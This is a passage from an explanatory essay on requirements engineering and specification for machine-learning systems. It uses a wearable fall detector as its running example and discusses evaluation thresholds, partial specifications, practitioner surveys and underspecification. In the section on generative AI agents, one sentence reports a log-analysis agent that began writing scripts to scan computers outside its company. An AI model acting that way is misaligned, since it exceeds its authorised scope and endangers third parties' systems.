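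Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base requirements on the image changes that people can tolerate. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise. About 2,000 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose between "car" and "not car", with five people judging each image. The researchers scored the size of each visible change from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, people were as accurate as on the original photographs up to a change of 0.84, and gave the same answers up to 0.91.

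Two requirements use those limits. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, as long as the change is within the limit. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep its original answers, right or wrong, as often as it does when the change is tiny, so a team can check it without labels.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some clearly fell short. One model's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Others were much closer. When the researchers added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. That is compatible with no fall at all, but the researchers wanted evidence that accuracy had not fallen, so they calculated an upper limit:

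0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45

The limit is above zero, so ResNet50 failed. A model that exactly met the requirement would pass this check only about one time in 20. The results therefore do not show that any of the 13 models met the requirements, which is a weaker finding than that all 13 violated them.

A model can also meet these requirements while being inaccurate. In the researchers' small illustration, ResNet50 recognises one of three original photographs and a third of the altered versions, which satisfies correctness-preservation. A model that answered "car" to every image would satisfy prediction-preservation perfectly. Both requirements therefore need a separate target for accuracy on the originals.

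For many tasks, human performance is unavailable or a poor standard. People cannot tell from 900 sensor readings whether someone fell, and a person watching a video has information that the watch lacks. *Developing AI Products Part 3* gives the example of an illness that physicians tend to misdiagnose, where a model that only matched them would be little help.

### Evaluations for language models

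Language models make it harder to define a correct output, because many different texts may be acceptable. Suppose the makers of the watch use a language model to write a short message to the ambulance crew. Kästner lists three ways of judging such text: comparing it with a reference answer, asking people to rate it, and checking particular properties, such as length or factual accuracy.

Alenezi calls the combination of evaluation data, measures and thresholds described earlier an "evaluation-led specification", and writes that teams increasingly use one to state their requirements for language models. The measures include a rubric for scoring the outputs. The specification is executable, and developers run it on every new version of the system. For the ambulance message, the rubric might require the wearer's address and forbid any medical condition not in the wearer's records, and the threshold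 might be that 95% of messages satisfy both requirements. The rubric and threshold closely resemble Berry's measures and acceptable values, but the team still has to record why 95% is good enough for an ambulance crew.

Alenezi calls the procedure that accepts or rejects a version a validation gate. Because it sees only a sample of outputs, it can make mistakes, and Alenezi counts a gate as statistically sound at level δ if

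Pr(accept | the system does not meet the specification) ≤ δ

Suppose the 95% should hold for all the messages the system will ever write, the team tests 500 typical ones, and δ is 5%. By the binomial distribution, the gate can allow at most 16 failures, so the pass mark is 96.8%. A system that gets 96% of its messages right meets the specification, but this gate would reject it about four times out of five. The team can reduce the chance of rejecting a system that meets the specification by testing more messages, or by accepting a larger δ, which increases the risk of passing a bad system.

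The score also depends on who or what applies the rubric. Teams often use another language model, which is a learned component too, so they need to compare its scores with human ones before relying on them. Some people will still disagree with the results. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that criteria for correctness often exist only in stakeholders' heads. For example, business staff may judge a model by whether it triggers actions at the rate they want, which may differ from what the model predicts.

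### Can one error violate an average?

All these proposals except Kästner's let somebody reject a model, mostly by counting its errors over many inputs. They disagree about where the standard comes from. Kuwajima and colleagues take it from an agreement with the client, Berry from the context of use, and Hu and colleagues from an experiment on people. But if the standard is an average, it is unclear what the developers should conclude from the single missed fall.

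An ordinary specification covers each input separately:

f(x) ∈ Y(x) for every valid input x

Here f(x) is the component's output and Y(x) is the set of acceptable outputs. One counterexample proves a violation. A specification stated as an average has a different form:

E[e(x)] ≤ τ

Here e(x) is 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, E is the average over the inputs the system will receive, and τ is the permitted error rate. Unless τ is zero, a single error is some evidence of a violation but not proof.

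An example from aviation shows how much evidence. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets a requirement for a component that recognises a type of airport sign while an aircraft taxis. The average probability of missing the sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000, per taxi operation. If the probability were exactly one in 5,000, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 operations would be

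1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

so a single miss would prove little. The chance of two or more would be less than 2%, and two misses would be a good reason to doubt that the component meets the requirement. The same paper classes every missed sign as a malfunction. This seems a better way of speaking than Kästner's advice to avoid the word "bug", because it keeps apart two questions, whether an output was wrong and whether the model is unacceptable. The developers of the watch can say straight away that the detector was wrong about the missed fall, but they need more data to say that it violates its specification.

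An average also doesn't specify how errors are distributed among wearers. A recall of 95% could mean that the detector catches 95% of each wearer's falls. If all wearers fall equally often, it could also mean that the detector catches every fall for 19 out of 20 wearers and none for the other one. If the detector gives the same output for the same readings, it will probably miss a similar fall by that wearer again. The requirement is that each wearer who falls gets help, but a specification stated as an overall average sets only a weaker requirement about wearers in general.

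Kuwajima and colleagues write that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when lives are at stake, yet the targets in their example are averages within each condition. Narrower conditions would help, but each one needs enough test data. With only 20 recordings of falls by wearers with a tremor, a single error changes the recall by five percentage points.

A team can also add a few rules that allow no exceptions. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* reports that some teams want to turn their experts' unwritten knowledge into conditional rules for what a model should do in specific situations. For the watch, one rule might be that a hard impact followed by five minutes without movement always triggers a call unless the wearer presses "I'm fine". A single violation would be a bug in the ordinary sense, and the developers could prevent it with conventional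 code that bypasses the detector.

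## Why are specifications for machine learning systems incomplete?

A team could not cover every fall by adding more rules like the one about a hard impact and five minutes without movement. Several obstacles would stop it, and they need different remedies. For example, a better definition of a fall won't help if the sensors cannot detect one, and collecting more recordings won't help the team decide what the watch is for.

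### Concepts that resist definition

A car that brakes for pedestrians must be able to detect them. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi and colleagues (2019) use "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. In a passage that Berry quotes, they imagine a requirement to detect a pedestrian's position to within 0.5 metres. Developers can measure half a metre, but it is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter or a cyclist pushing a bicycle.

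Rahimi and colleagues propose using the Web to build a benchmark of what people generally accept as a pedestrian. The resulting specification might require the component to detect pedestrians on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. Berry objects that it is unclear how they derive this list, or why it is easier to act on than the half-metre requirement. The list doesn't define "pedestrian", since it uses the word, but it does help a team find gaps in its data. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, point out that a detector may never have seen a wheelchair user in training or testing. A team that lists wheelchair users can count how many appear in its data.

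A single entry in a list can still cover groups that differ. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that compared adult and child pedestrians while keeping the weather, walking speed, location and clothing the same. The detector failed systematically for children. Adults and children can both be "on foot", so the list would not have prompted anyone to test them separately.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests replacing "pedestrian" with "person", which is closer to what the designers mean. This settles whether someone on a scooter or in a wheelchair counts, but a program still needs to recognise a person in an image. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call this the grounding problem. They describe a pedestrian as a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected.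 To check this description, a program would need definitions of "leg" and "arm" in terms of pixels, and nobody can write those completely either.

The word "fall" is hard to specify for a wearable fall detector. The development team can decide whether a slow slide from a chair counts. But the definition that Bagalà and colleagues used requires the event to be unexpected, and an accelerometer cannot measure what the wearer expected. Taken literally, that definition also excludes volunteers who fall on purpose, although developers label those recordings as falls.

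### Inputs with too many dimensions

Many specifications include a precondition, which is a condition that an input must meet before anyone can expect a correct output. A square-root function might require a number that isn't negative. Kuwajima and colleagues assume that engineers define preconditions as ranges of input values, and argue that this is difficult when an input consists of many numbers. Even a small greyscale image, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, has 784 of them. With 256 shades for each pixel, the number of possible images is

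256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

If each of the 900 readings in the watch's recording can take 65,536 values, there are about 10⁴³³⁵ possible recordings. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

With this many possible inputs, developers can't list the correct output for each one, but they may still be able to write a specification. A list of 1,000 whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has about 10⁹⁶³³ possible values, yet the rule "return the same numbers in ascending order" specifies what a sorting program should do with every one of them. Images have no short rule of this kind. Developers can easily require every pixel value to be between 0 and 255, but random noise and a street scene both meet that condition. The preconditions they want, such as "it is daylight" or "the watch is on the wrist", describe the world, and nobody knows how to translate them fully into limits on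 pixels or sensor readings.

Kuwajima and colleagues note that when a specification omits preconditions, the training data contain them implicitly. For example, a detector trained only on recordings from wrist-worn watches depends on that condition even if nobody wrote it down. They reviewed 366 quality measures and identified eight that a team cannot take properly without a fuller specification. Four depend on missing preconditions, such as the number of different contexts in which people will use the product, and the other four depend on a definition of correct behaviour.

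For some tasks, no rule based on the available inputs could be right in every case. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes a hypothetical drone that uses accelerometers, a laser altimeter and its airspeed to detect whether it has landed. After a very smooth landing on wet ground, reflections might disrupt the altimeter's reading while the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the readings could resemble those from flight. If they were identical, no rule could use them to distinguish landing from flight, and the designers would need another sensor. The watch has the same problem if sliding slowly to the floor produces the same readings as sitting down on the floor to play with a grandchild.

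### Open environments

A system's environment can have a very large number of possible situations without being open-ended. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) contrasts self-driving cars with a chess robot, which can observe its whole environment without ambiguity. Chess has more positions than anyone could list, but its rules determine all of them in advance, including which kinds of pieces can appear.

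Streets have no such rules. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call an environment an "open context" if it is too complex to describe completely at any one time and keeps changing. They expect new forms of transport to appear in cities, and people to behave differently once automated cars are common, so the product itself causes some of the change. Similarly, wearers who trust the watch might go for walks they would previously have avoided, and fall in places where nobody made recordings.

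Engineers usually respond by restricting a system's operational design domain, which defines where and when it operates. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, requires every data sample that contains pedestrians to contain exactly one. Restrictions like these make data requirements much easier to write, but SMIRK's data therefore provide no direct evidence about two people crossing together.

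The restrictions also have to mention the right conditions. *From Failure to Alignment* reports that its detector failed again when fog was added. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with the training data and concludes that the operating domain had not defined its visibility assumptions carefully enough.

Another response is to add a special function for each gap found in use. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that this makes vehicles increasingly complex without solving the general problem, because the long tail of rare situations has no known end.

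Restricting the domain works best when a system can decline to operate outside it. An automated car, for example, can stop at the side of the road. The makers of a watch that detects falls can exclude swimming in the manual, though they can hardly exclude use on carpets. Excluding swimming narrows the specification, but a wearer who falls beside the pool still needs help.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

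Some requirements missing from a specification are already known to somebody. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Siemens on a detector for cooling faults in electric motors. Over three workshops, two Siemens engineers and two researchers drew a diagram of causes and effects. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow that cools it. If vibration and reduced airflow usually occur together in the training data, a model could learn to treat vibration as a sign of a cooling fault. It would then raise false alarms for mechanical faults that don't affect cooling.

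With this knowledge in the diagram, the group could derive requirements from it. The training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault, and the model must not rely on vibration alone. The system also needs a sensor for the surrounding temperature, because sudden changes in it affect the motor's surface temperature. The example shows that experts can supply missing requirements, but Heyn and colleagues did not compare detectors built with and without these requirements, so it does not show how much they improve a model.

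If developers don't ask the experts, they still make assumptions through their choice of data. Suppose the watch's developers record falls by frail hospital patients and take all their other recordings from healthy volunteers. Frail people tend to walk slowly and are also more likely to fall, so the detector could learn that slow steps before an impact indicate a fall. A physiotherapist would probably notice the problem and ask for recordings of frail people who sit down heavily without falling. The developers can fill this gap through ordinary elicitation, but no interview will give them a definition of a fall in terms of 900 readings.

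*Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) notes that poorly specified data and annotations make data requirements for cars ambiguous, which makes safety-critical software harder to verify.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and the explicit specification they build it from. They give three sources: a complex and unpredictable environment, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The gap therefore results partly from problems like those above, but the transfer of decisions adds a new one. People doing a job use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and *Safe AI* (2022) counts human intuition and ethical judgement among the things that designers cannot specify.

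For example, a driver might cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, although traffic law forbids it. Other drivers expect this, and a car that stopped and waited might be hit from behind. The designers of an automated car have to decide beforehand when it may break the rule.

Burton and colleagues' other example is AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection. The system uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors intend to cure the patient, but the system's specification is to choose actions that will probably lead to states with higher scores. The electronic record leaves out some of the fluid a patient loses, and the system cannot examine the patient, so it might recommend more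 fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning moves the specification problem without solving it. Developers no longer have to write the rules or derive a full specification of the behaviour, but they do have to show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended, and they still have no complete statement of that intention.

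Even a perfect fall detector would leave the watch's specification incomplete. After a fall, the controller checks only whether the wearer presses "I'm fine" in time, whereas a neighbour who finds someone on the floor can decide whether to call an ambulance, a relative or nobody. A wearer who hits their head, gets up and presses the button may need help more than one who is unhurt but slow to reach it.

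### Would a complete specification make learning unnecessary?

If developers use machine learning because they cannot specify a task, it seems unreasonable to ask them for a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki apply this idea to safety-critical car software with a rule they call a decision gate, which requires developers to write an ordinary program whenever one can acceptably meet the safety requirement. The rule allows machine learning for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can state all the conditions for being a pedestrian. It requires an ordinary program for "detect obstacles within 10 meters", because engineers can specify that task precisely and use radar or laser sensors with conventional signal processing. Banks and Ashmore similarly write that machine learning is arguably inappropriate for safety-related uses if developers can specify the exact behaviour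 they expect.

Where teams follow this rule, learned components will nearly always have incomplete specifications, because the teams will have programmed the components they could specify completely. The watch's controller, for example, has a complete specification, but its detector does not. So an incomplete specification is often the reason for choosing machine learning, and doesn't by itself show that the developers were careless.

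But the rule is advice about safety, and the argument doesn't hold for machine learning in general, because a complete specification doesn't always lead to a practical program. The rules of chess determine which moves are winning, but checking every continuation would take far too long, so developers train neural networks to evaluate positions. In other cases, a complete specification may be possible but too expensive to write. According to the abstract of a talk called *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, most complex functions that deal with the open world either fall into this group or are impossible to specify completely. A team that forgoes a complete specification because of its cost has made a choice that others can question.

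Developers can still specify some requirements. *ROAD-R* (2022) adds logical requirements to a dataset of driving scenes. One might, for example, forbid a model to label the same traffic light both red and green. The best models then available violated the requirements most of the time. The researchers then used the requirements to build models that always satisfied them and performed better. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) points out that the vehicle as a whole must satisfy such requirements anyway, and questions why developers routinely ignore them when building the learned component. The obstacles above do not explain this omission, because people could state these rules but had not given them to the models.

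### Partial specifications

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in cars, assumes that engineers completely specify a component's safety requirements, so that they can check each stage of development against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the standard's methods by how strongly it recommends them, and calculated that about 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would still be usable without a specification, even if people could understand how the component worked.

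They propose replacing the complete specification with requirements on the data and the strongest partial specification that developers can write. A partial specification has the form

for every input x: if x satisfies the precondition, then x and the output f(x) together satisfy the postcondition

Unlike a training set, a specification covers inputs that nobody has collected. Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and partial if it sometimes leaves a choice. A partial specification can still include everything people need. For example, a specification for the watch's message to the ambulance crew could reasonably allow many wordings.

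Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds of rule for pedestrians, and most have a counterpart for falls.

| Kind of rule | Pedestrian detector | Fall detector |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. | The watch moved during the recording. |
| Sufficient condition | A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian. | No obvious candidate: a moment of weightlessness and a hard impact could be a dropped watch. |
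| Invariant | Moving the scene sideways in the image does not change the answer. | Turning the watch round on the wrist does not change the answer. |
| Constraint from context | A figure in a shop window is not a pedestrian, because it may be a mannequin. | A watch on its charger has not recorded a fall. |

Some of these rules have exceptions. Salay and Czarnecki say that an object 8 feet tall or more is not a pedestrian "with high likelihood", which allows for a performer on stilts. Yang and colleagues suggest treating such expectations as soft specifications and measuring how often a model violates them.

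The invariant for the watch is easy to write, despite the 10⁴³³⁵ possible recordings. If the wearer straps the watch on with its buttons facing the other way, two of the three axes reverse for both the accelerometer and the gyroscope. Let g be the operation that changes the sign of those four channels, or 600 of the 900 readings. Then

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every recording x

Developers can test this on any recording without defining a fall, listing situations, or deciding whether the recording shows a fall.

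However, a detector that never reports a fall would satisfy every rule in the last column. The necessary condition and the constraint from context only prevent false alarms, and the invariant only requires consistency. The developers need a sufficient condition to require the detector to catch falls, and the grounding problem makes that the hardest kind of rule to write.

For some components, Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing the requirement with a stricter one that developers can specify. A car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians, so it doesn't always need to tell them apart, though it does if a collision is unavoidable and it has to choose what to hit. The rule about a hard impact and five minutes without movement uses the same idea. It specifies when to call for help instead of what a fall is, so a dropped watch will sometimes trigger a call. But the rule misses a wearer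 who slides slowly to the floor, or who keeps moving while unable to get up. For those falls, the developers still depend on the detector and on having recorded enough similar falls.

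## Is the difference one of kind or of degree, and what do practitioners report?

The rule about a hard impact and five minutes without movement is ordinary code, while the detector it backs up is a trained model, so the watch's makers have to do requirements work for both. Researchers disagree about how different the two jobs are. Some argue that machine learning needs a new kind of requirements engineering, while others think it mostly makes old difficulties worse, in which case teams could keep using the methods they already know.

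### Arguments for a difference in kind

Nobody writes the behaviour of a trained component. A reviewer can ask whoever set the controller's timer to 30 seconds why they chose that value, but can't ask the same about the patterns that the detector treats as falls, because nobody chose them.

Developers also cannot promise a level of accuracy before they have trained a model. An engineer who agrees to a 30-second timer knows that it is possible, but can't know the same about a recall of 95%, because the sensor readings may not contain enough information to reach it, however much data the team collects. *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* (Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reports that this uncertainty makes it hard to predict a project's schedule and cost, or even whether the project is feasible.

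Correctness is also statistical for the detector. A proof can establish that the controller's code meets its specification for every input, but developers have to measure whether the detector catches 95% of falls, because that depends on how wearers fall as well as on the program. In Zave and Jackson's notation, I ⊨ S is a matter of logic for the controller, but Berry accepts that its truth becomes an empirical question too when the specification includes training data about the world.

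### Arguments for a difference of degree

Berry nevertheless concludes that requirements engineering for AI is "not very different" from requirements engineering for any complex system that interacts with the real world. In both, engineers have to learn how people will use the system, choose measures and decide which trade-offs are acceptable. Berry compares the targets for a learned component to old quality requirements such as "fast response time" and "friendly user interface". Some response times are clearly good and others clearly bad, but no natural boundary separates them, and the same is true of recall.

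Some conventional requirements are also statistical. If the watch had to connect 99% of its emergency calls within ten seconds, nobody could prove from the code that it would, because the result depends on the phone networks. Conventional specifications can also be incomplete. The A320's lock contained no learned component, but its designers still failed to provide for a landing with too little weight on the wheels.

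The idea of leaving requirements decisions until later also did not originate with machine learning. A self-adaptive system changes its own configuration while it runs, for example by switching off a minor function when a server is overloaded. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2010 proposal by Sawyer and colleagues that such systems should keep their requirements available at run time and reason about them. Designers leave some decisions until run time because they cannot foresee the load or the available resources.

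Self-adaptive systems are only a partial precedent. Cannavale and colleagues point out that these systems deal with an uncertain environment through an automatic feedback loop, whereas an AI agent's own behaviour is uncertain and people revise the requirements during development. The fall detector's developers face both kinds of uncertainty. They cannot foresee every floor, which is a problem self-adaptive systems share, but they also cannot predict how the detector will respond even to a floor they do foresee, and for that self-adaptive systems offer no precedent.

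### What practitioners find difficult

Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019) analysed questionnaire responses from 278 people with practical experience of machine learning systems. The respondents named requirements work as the most difficult activity. The causes they selected included imperfect accuracy, uncertain behaviour and the lack of an "oracle", a way to tell what the correct output is. These causes closely match the arguments for a difference in kind. But the questionnaire offered predefined answers, as Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) note in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, so it cannot show whether respondents would have named these causes unprompted.

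A later survey supports the ranking. Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, analysed 188 complete responses from 25 countries, which they collected between January and April 2022. Of seven stages in a machine learning project, respondents rated understanding the problem and its requirements as both the most relevant and the most complex. They could choose several answers to each of the questions below. (A notebook is an interactive document in which data scientists write and run code, and a user story is a short description of something a user wants to do.)

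| Question | Leading answers |
|---|---|
| Who handles requirements? | Project leaders 56%, data scientists 55%, business analysts 30%, requirements engineers 11% |
| How do teams document them? | Notebooks 37%, user stories 36%, requirements lists 30%, not at all 17% |
| Which quality requirements are critical? | Data quality 70%, model reliability 43%, system performance 41%, explainability 38% |
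| Which requirements activities are hardest? | Managing customer expectations 67%, aligning requirements with data 57%, resolving conflicts 39% |

These figures are less precise than the reported statistics suggest. For project leaders, the researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 56.2% to 56.7%, which is far too narrow for 170 answers. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 170), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 49% to 64%. The published interval seems to describe the average of 1,000 resamples of the answers, and drawing more resamples makes that average more precise without adding any respondents. Notebooks lead user stories by only about two respondents, which is little support for the researchers' conclusion that notebooks dominate.

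The low figure for requirements engineers is much clearer, though the sample may exaggerate it. Data scientists were the largest group of respondents, and only two people identified themselves as requirements engineers. The researchers recruited respondents through partner companies and social media.

Alves and colleagues conclude that practices differ from those in conventional projects but that the underlying problems are comparable. In 262 free-text answers, respondents mostly described trouble understanding the business, unclear goals, unavailable customers and poor communication, all familiar from conventional projects. However, the researchers asked about problems at each stage, and this analysis covers only the stage of understanding the problem and its requirements. Someone who struggled to decide whether a model was good enough might have mentioned that under a later stage. The finding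 therefore shows that machine learning projects have the old problems, but it doesn't rule out new ones. Aligning requirements with data is a good candidate for a new one, since conventional developers don't usually derive a program's rules from data. Kalinowski and colleagues' 2024 report uses the same 188 responses, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

### Quality requirements without agreed measures

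In the same survey, about 11% of respondents reported that their projects did not consider quality requirements. Projects that do consider them can have trouble defining them. In *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023) combined ten interviews with a survey that ran from September 2021 to April 2022. The survey drew 42 responses, and they analysed 30 of them (Habibullah, 2023, *Understanding and Managing Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*).

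Most participants agreed that people define and measure some qualities, such as maintainability, differently for machine learning than for conventional software. They had standard measures for accuracy but found fairness and explainability hard to quantify. Most defined quality requirements for the whole system, several defined them for the model, and few defined them for the data. Several interviewees found it difficult to say how they recorded their measurements.

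Fairness is hard to define because people have to agree on what to measure as well as on the number, whereas with response time they mostly argue about the number. Suppose again that the watch's detector catches 90% of falls and raises a false alarm on 1% of other recordings, for frail and fit wearers alike. If one recording in 100 is a fall for frail wearers and one in 1,000 for fit ones, about 48% of the alarms are real in the frail group but only 8% in the fit group. The detector is fair if fairness means equal recall, but unfair if it means that an alarm should be equally trustworthy for everyone.

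Even so, this looks more like a difference of degree. Habibullah and colleagues note that researchers have worked on quality requirements for more than 40 years without agreeing when and how to elicit, document and validate them. The evidence of differing definitions also comes mainly from the ten interviews, because the survey gave respondents definitions of the 25 qualities it listed. Some of the gaps may close, as *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, a later thesis, offers definitions and measures of maintainability that account for the part of a system they apply to.

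### What the research literature proposes

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a mapping study, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022) classified the 43 relevant papers they found from 2010 to mid-2021, 30 of which contained some empirical work. They concluded that existing requirements methods were not adequately adaptable to AI. Of the nine challenges they list, the papers most often mentioned data requirements and trade-offs, such as how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

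Habiba and colleagues' newer study covers 126 papers up to July 2023. The most common challenges were specification, explainability and the gap between machine learning engineers and users. The researchers also counted how many papers used existing practices and how many proposed new ones.

| Activity | Papers using existing practices | Papers proposing new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 40 | 16 |
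| Analysis | 3 | 33 |
| Specification | 3 | 30 |
| Validation | 3 | 8 |

These counts qualify Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion. Researchers mostly use familiar methods, above all interviews, to find out what people need, but they propose new methods for analysing those needs and writing specifications. This is roughly what one would expect if learned components differ mainly in how hard they are to specify.

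A count of new proposals is weak evidence that old methods fail. Habiba and colleagues include Berry's scheme among the 30 new specification practices, although Berry thinks the work is not very different from ordinary requirements engineering. Their search required both "requirements" and a term for AI in a paper's title, so it would probably miss a team that used ordinary methods on an AI product and saw no reason to write about requirements. Both mapping studies also cite Vogelsang and Borg's four interviews for several of their challenges, so the two are not independent. Habiba and colleagues still leave the question of whether requirements engineering for machine learning is distinct to future research.

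### Generative AI agents

A generative AI agent combines a language model with software tools, such as search or database access, to carry out a task for a user. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States who helped decide what such agents should do. They found a recurring cycle in which a team identifies a need, builds an agent, watches what it does and revises the requirements.

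One interviewee described a log-analysis agent that took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan computers outside the company. The interviewee then proposed rewriting its instructions. Another team noticed unjustified confidence when it reviewed failures, added a requirement against it and delayed the release. Over such cycles, a requirement tends to change from a description of a need into a set of criteria for evaluating behaviour, which agrees with Alenezi's account of evaluation-led specification. As in the survey by Alves and colleagues, the people who build the system do much of the requirements work. Of the 36 interviewees, 26 were software developers or engineers, though neither study used a random sample.

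Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that iteration is not new, citing the 2001 "Twin Peaks" model, in which requirements and software architecture develop together. They argue that the change in the requirement itself is new, and so is the use of the agent's instructions as both requirement and implementation. The cycle isn't universal. One interviewee worked on a small, well-defined project whose first written requirements were nearly right.

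Cannavale and colleagues attribute the cycle to agents' non-determinism, meaning that the same input can lead to different behaviour. This probably explains why teams repeat their tests, but not why they find missing requirements. A fall detector that always gives the same output for the same readings can also surprise its developers, and so can an agent that misreads its role the same way every time.

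### The same task with and without machine learning

Nearly all of this evidence is self-report. Cannavale and colleagues, for example, did not examine their interviewees' instructions or test results. None of these studies compares projects that are alike except that one uses machine learning. The closest, as Cannavale and colleagues describe it, is a 2021 study in which Wan and colleagues combined 14 interviews with a survey of 342 people in 26 countries. They reported systematic differences between machine learning and other software development, including in requirements work. But people tend to use machine learning for tasks they cannot specify, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

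Engineers have built fall detectors both with machine learning and with hand-set thresholds, so fall detection offers a rough way to separate the effects of the task from those of the method. Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 algorithms with hand-set thresholds. Correctness was still statistical, and developers could not promise a given accuracy on real falls from good results on simulated ones. So two of the claimed differences, statistical correctness and unpredictable accuracy, come at least partly from the task.

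The claim that nobody writes the behaviour holds up better. With hand-set thresholds, engineers can check that the code follows the written thresholds by reading it, but they have to measure whether those thresholds catch real falls. A trained detector has no written thresholds to check the code against, so engineers can only measure how well it catches falls. This is a difference in kind, but it may matter less to wearers than to engineers. All 13 algorithms may have followed their written thresholds exactly, and they still missed 43% of the falls on average.

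## What does it mean for a training pipeline to be underspecified?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a model, underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". A predictor is a trained model. For example, a team that trains a fall detector twice on the same recordings, changing only the random seed, generally gets two different sets of weights, whereas an engineer who builds one twice from the same hand-set thresholds gets the same detector. If both trained detectors score 95% on the held-out test, the team can't use that score to choose between them, even though one might catch a fall on carpet that the other misses.

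### More unknowns than equations

The 2020 version of the paper compares the problem to a system with more unknowns than equations. The equation w₁ + w₂ = 1, for example, has infinitely many solutions, so choosing one requires a criterion beyond the equation itself.

A very simple fall detector shows how training can produce such a system. Suppose it measures only impact and stillness, and raises the alarm when

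w₁ × impact + w₂ × stillness > 0.5

In the recordings from the senior homes, every fall has the value 1 for both features, and every other recording has 0 for both. The detector's output matches every label if and only if w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns.

The starting weights determine which solution training reaches. Because the two features are always equal, the loss has the same slope for both weights. The optimiser therefore moves both by the same amount at each step, and the difference between them never changes. A detector that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and one that starts at (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

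When a wearer falls on carpet, with an impact of 0.3 and a stillness of 0.9, the first detector outputs 0.42 and does not raise the alarm, while the second outputs 0.78 and does. The held-out recordings come from the same senior homes, so both detectors classify all of them correctly.

### The near-optimal set

D'Amour and colleagues write f for a predictor and F for the function class, which contains every predictor that the chosen type of model can express. P is the distribution that the training data come from. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on that distribution:

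R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, and a held-out test estimates the average. F* is the set of predictors whose risk is about as low as possible. If ε is the largest difference in risk that the team would ignore, then

F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest risk of any predictor in F. For the simple detector, F* contains every pair of weights that adds up to 1, or nearly so.

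A pipeline that selects predictors only by their held-out risk has no basis for choosing within F*, so other factors determine which member it returns. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) mentions the random seed, the order of the data and the hardware.

The problem remains even without the randomness. If the developers always start both weights at 0, they always get (0.5, 0.5), which outputs 0.6 for the fall on carpet and catches it. But they were lucky, since their data didn't support equal weights any more than any other pair in F*.

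A large F* can also be harmless. Swapping two units in a neural network, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing any output. Underspecification matters when members of F* behave differently on inputs that people care about but the held-out test doesn't cover.

### An epidemic with two possible peaks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered:

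dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which someone is infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

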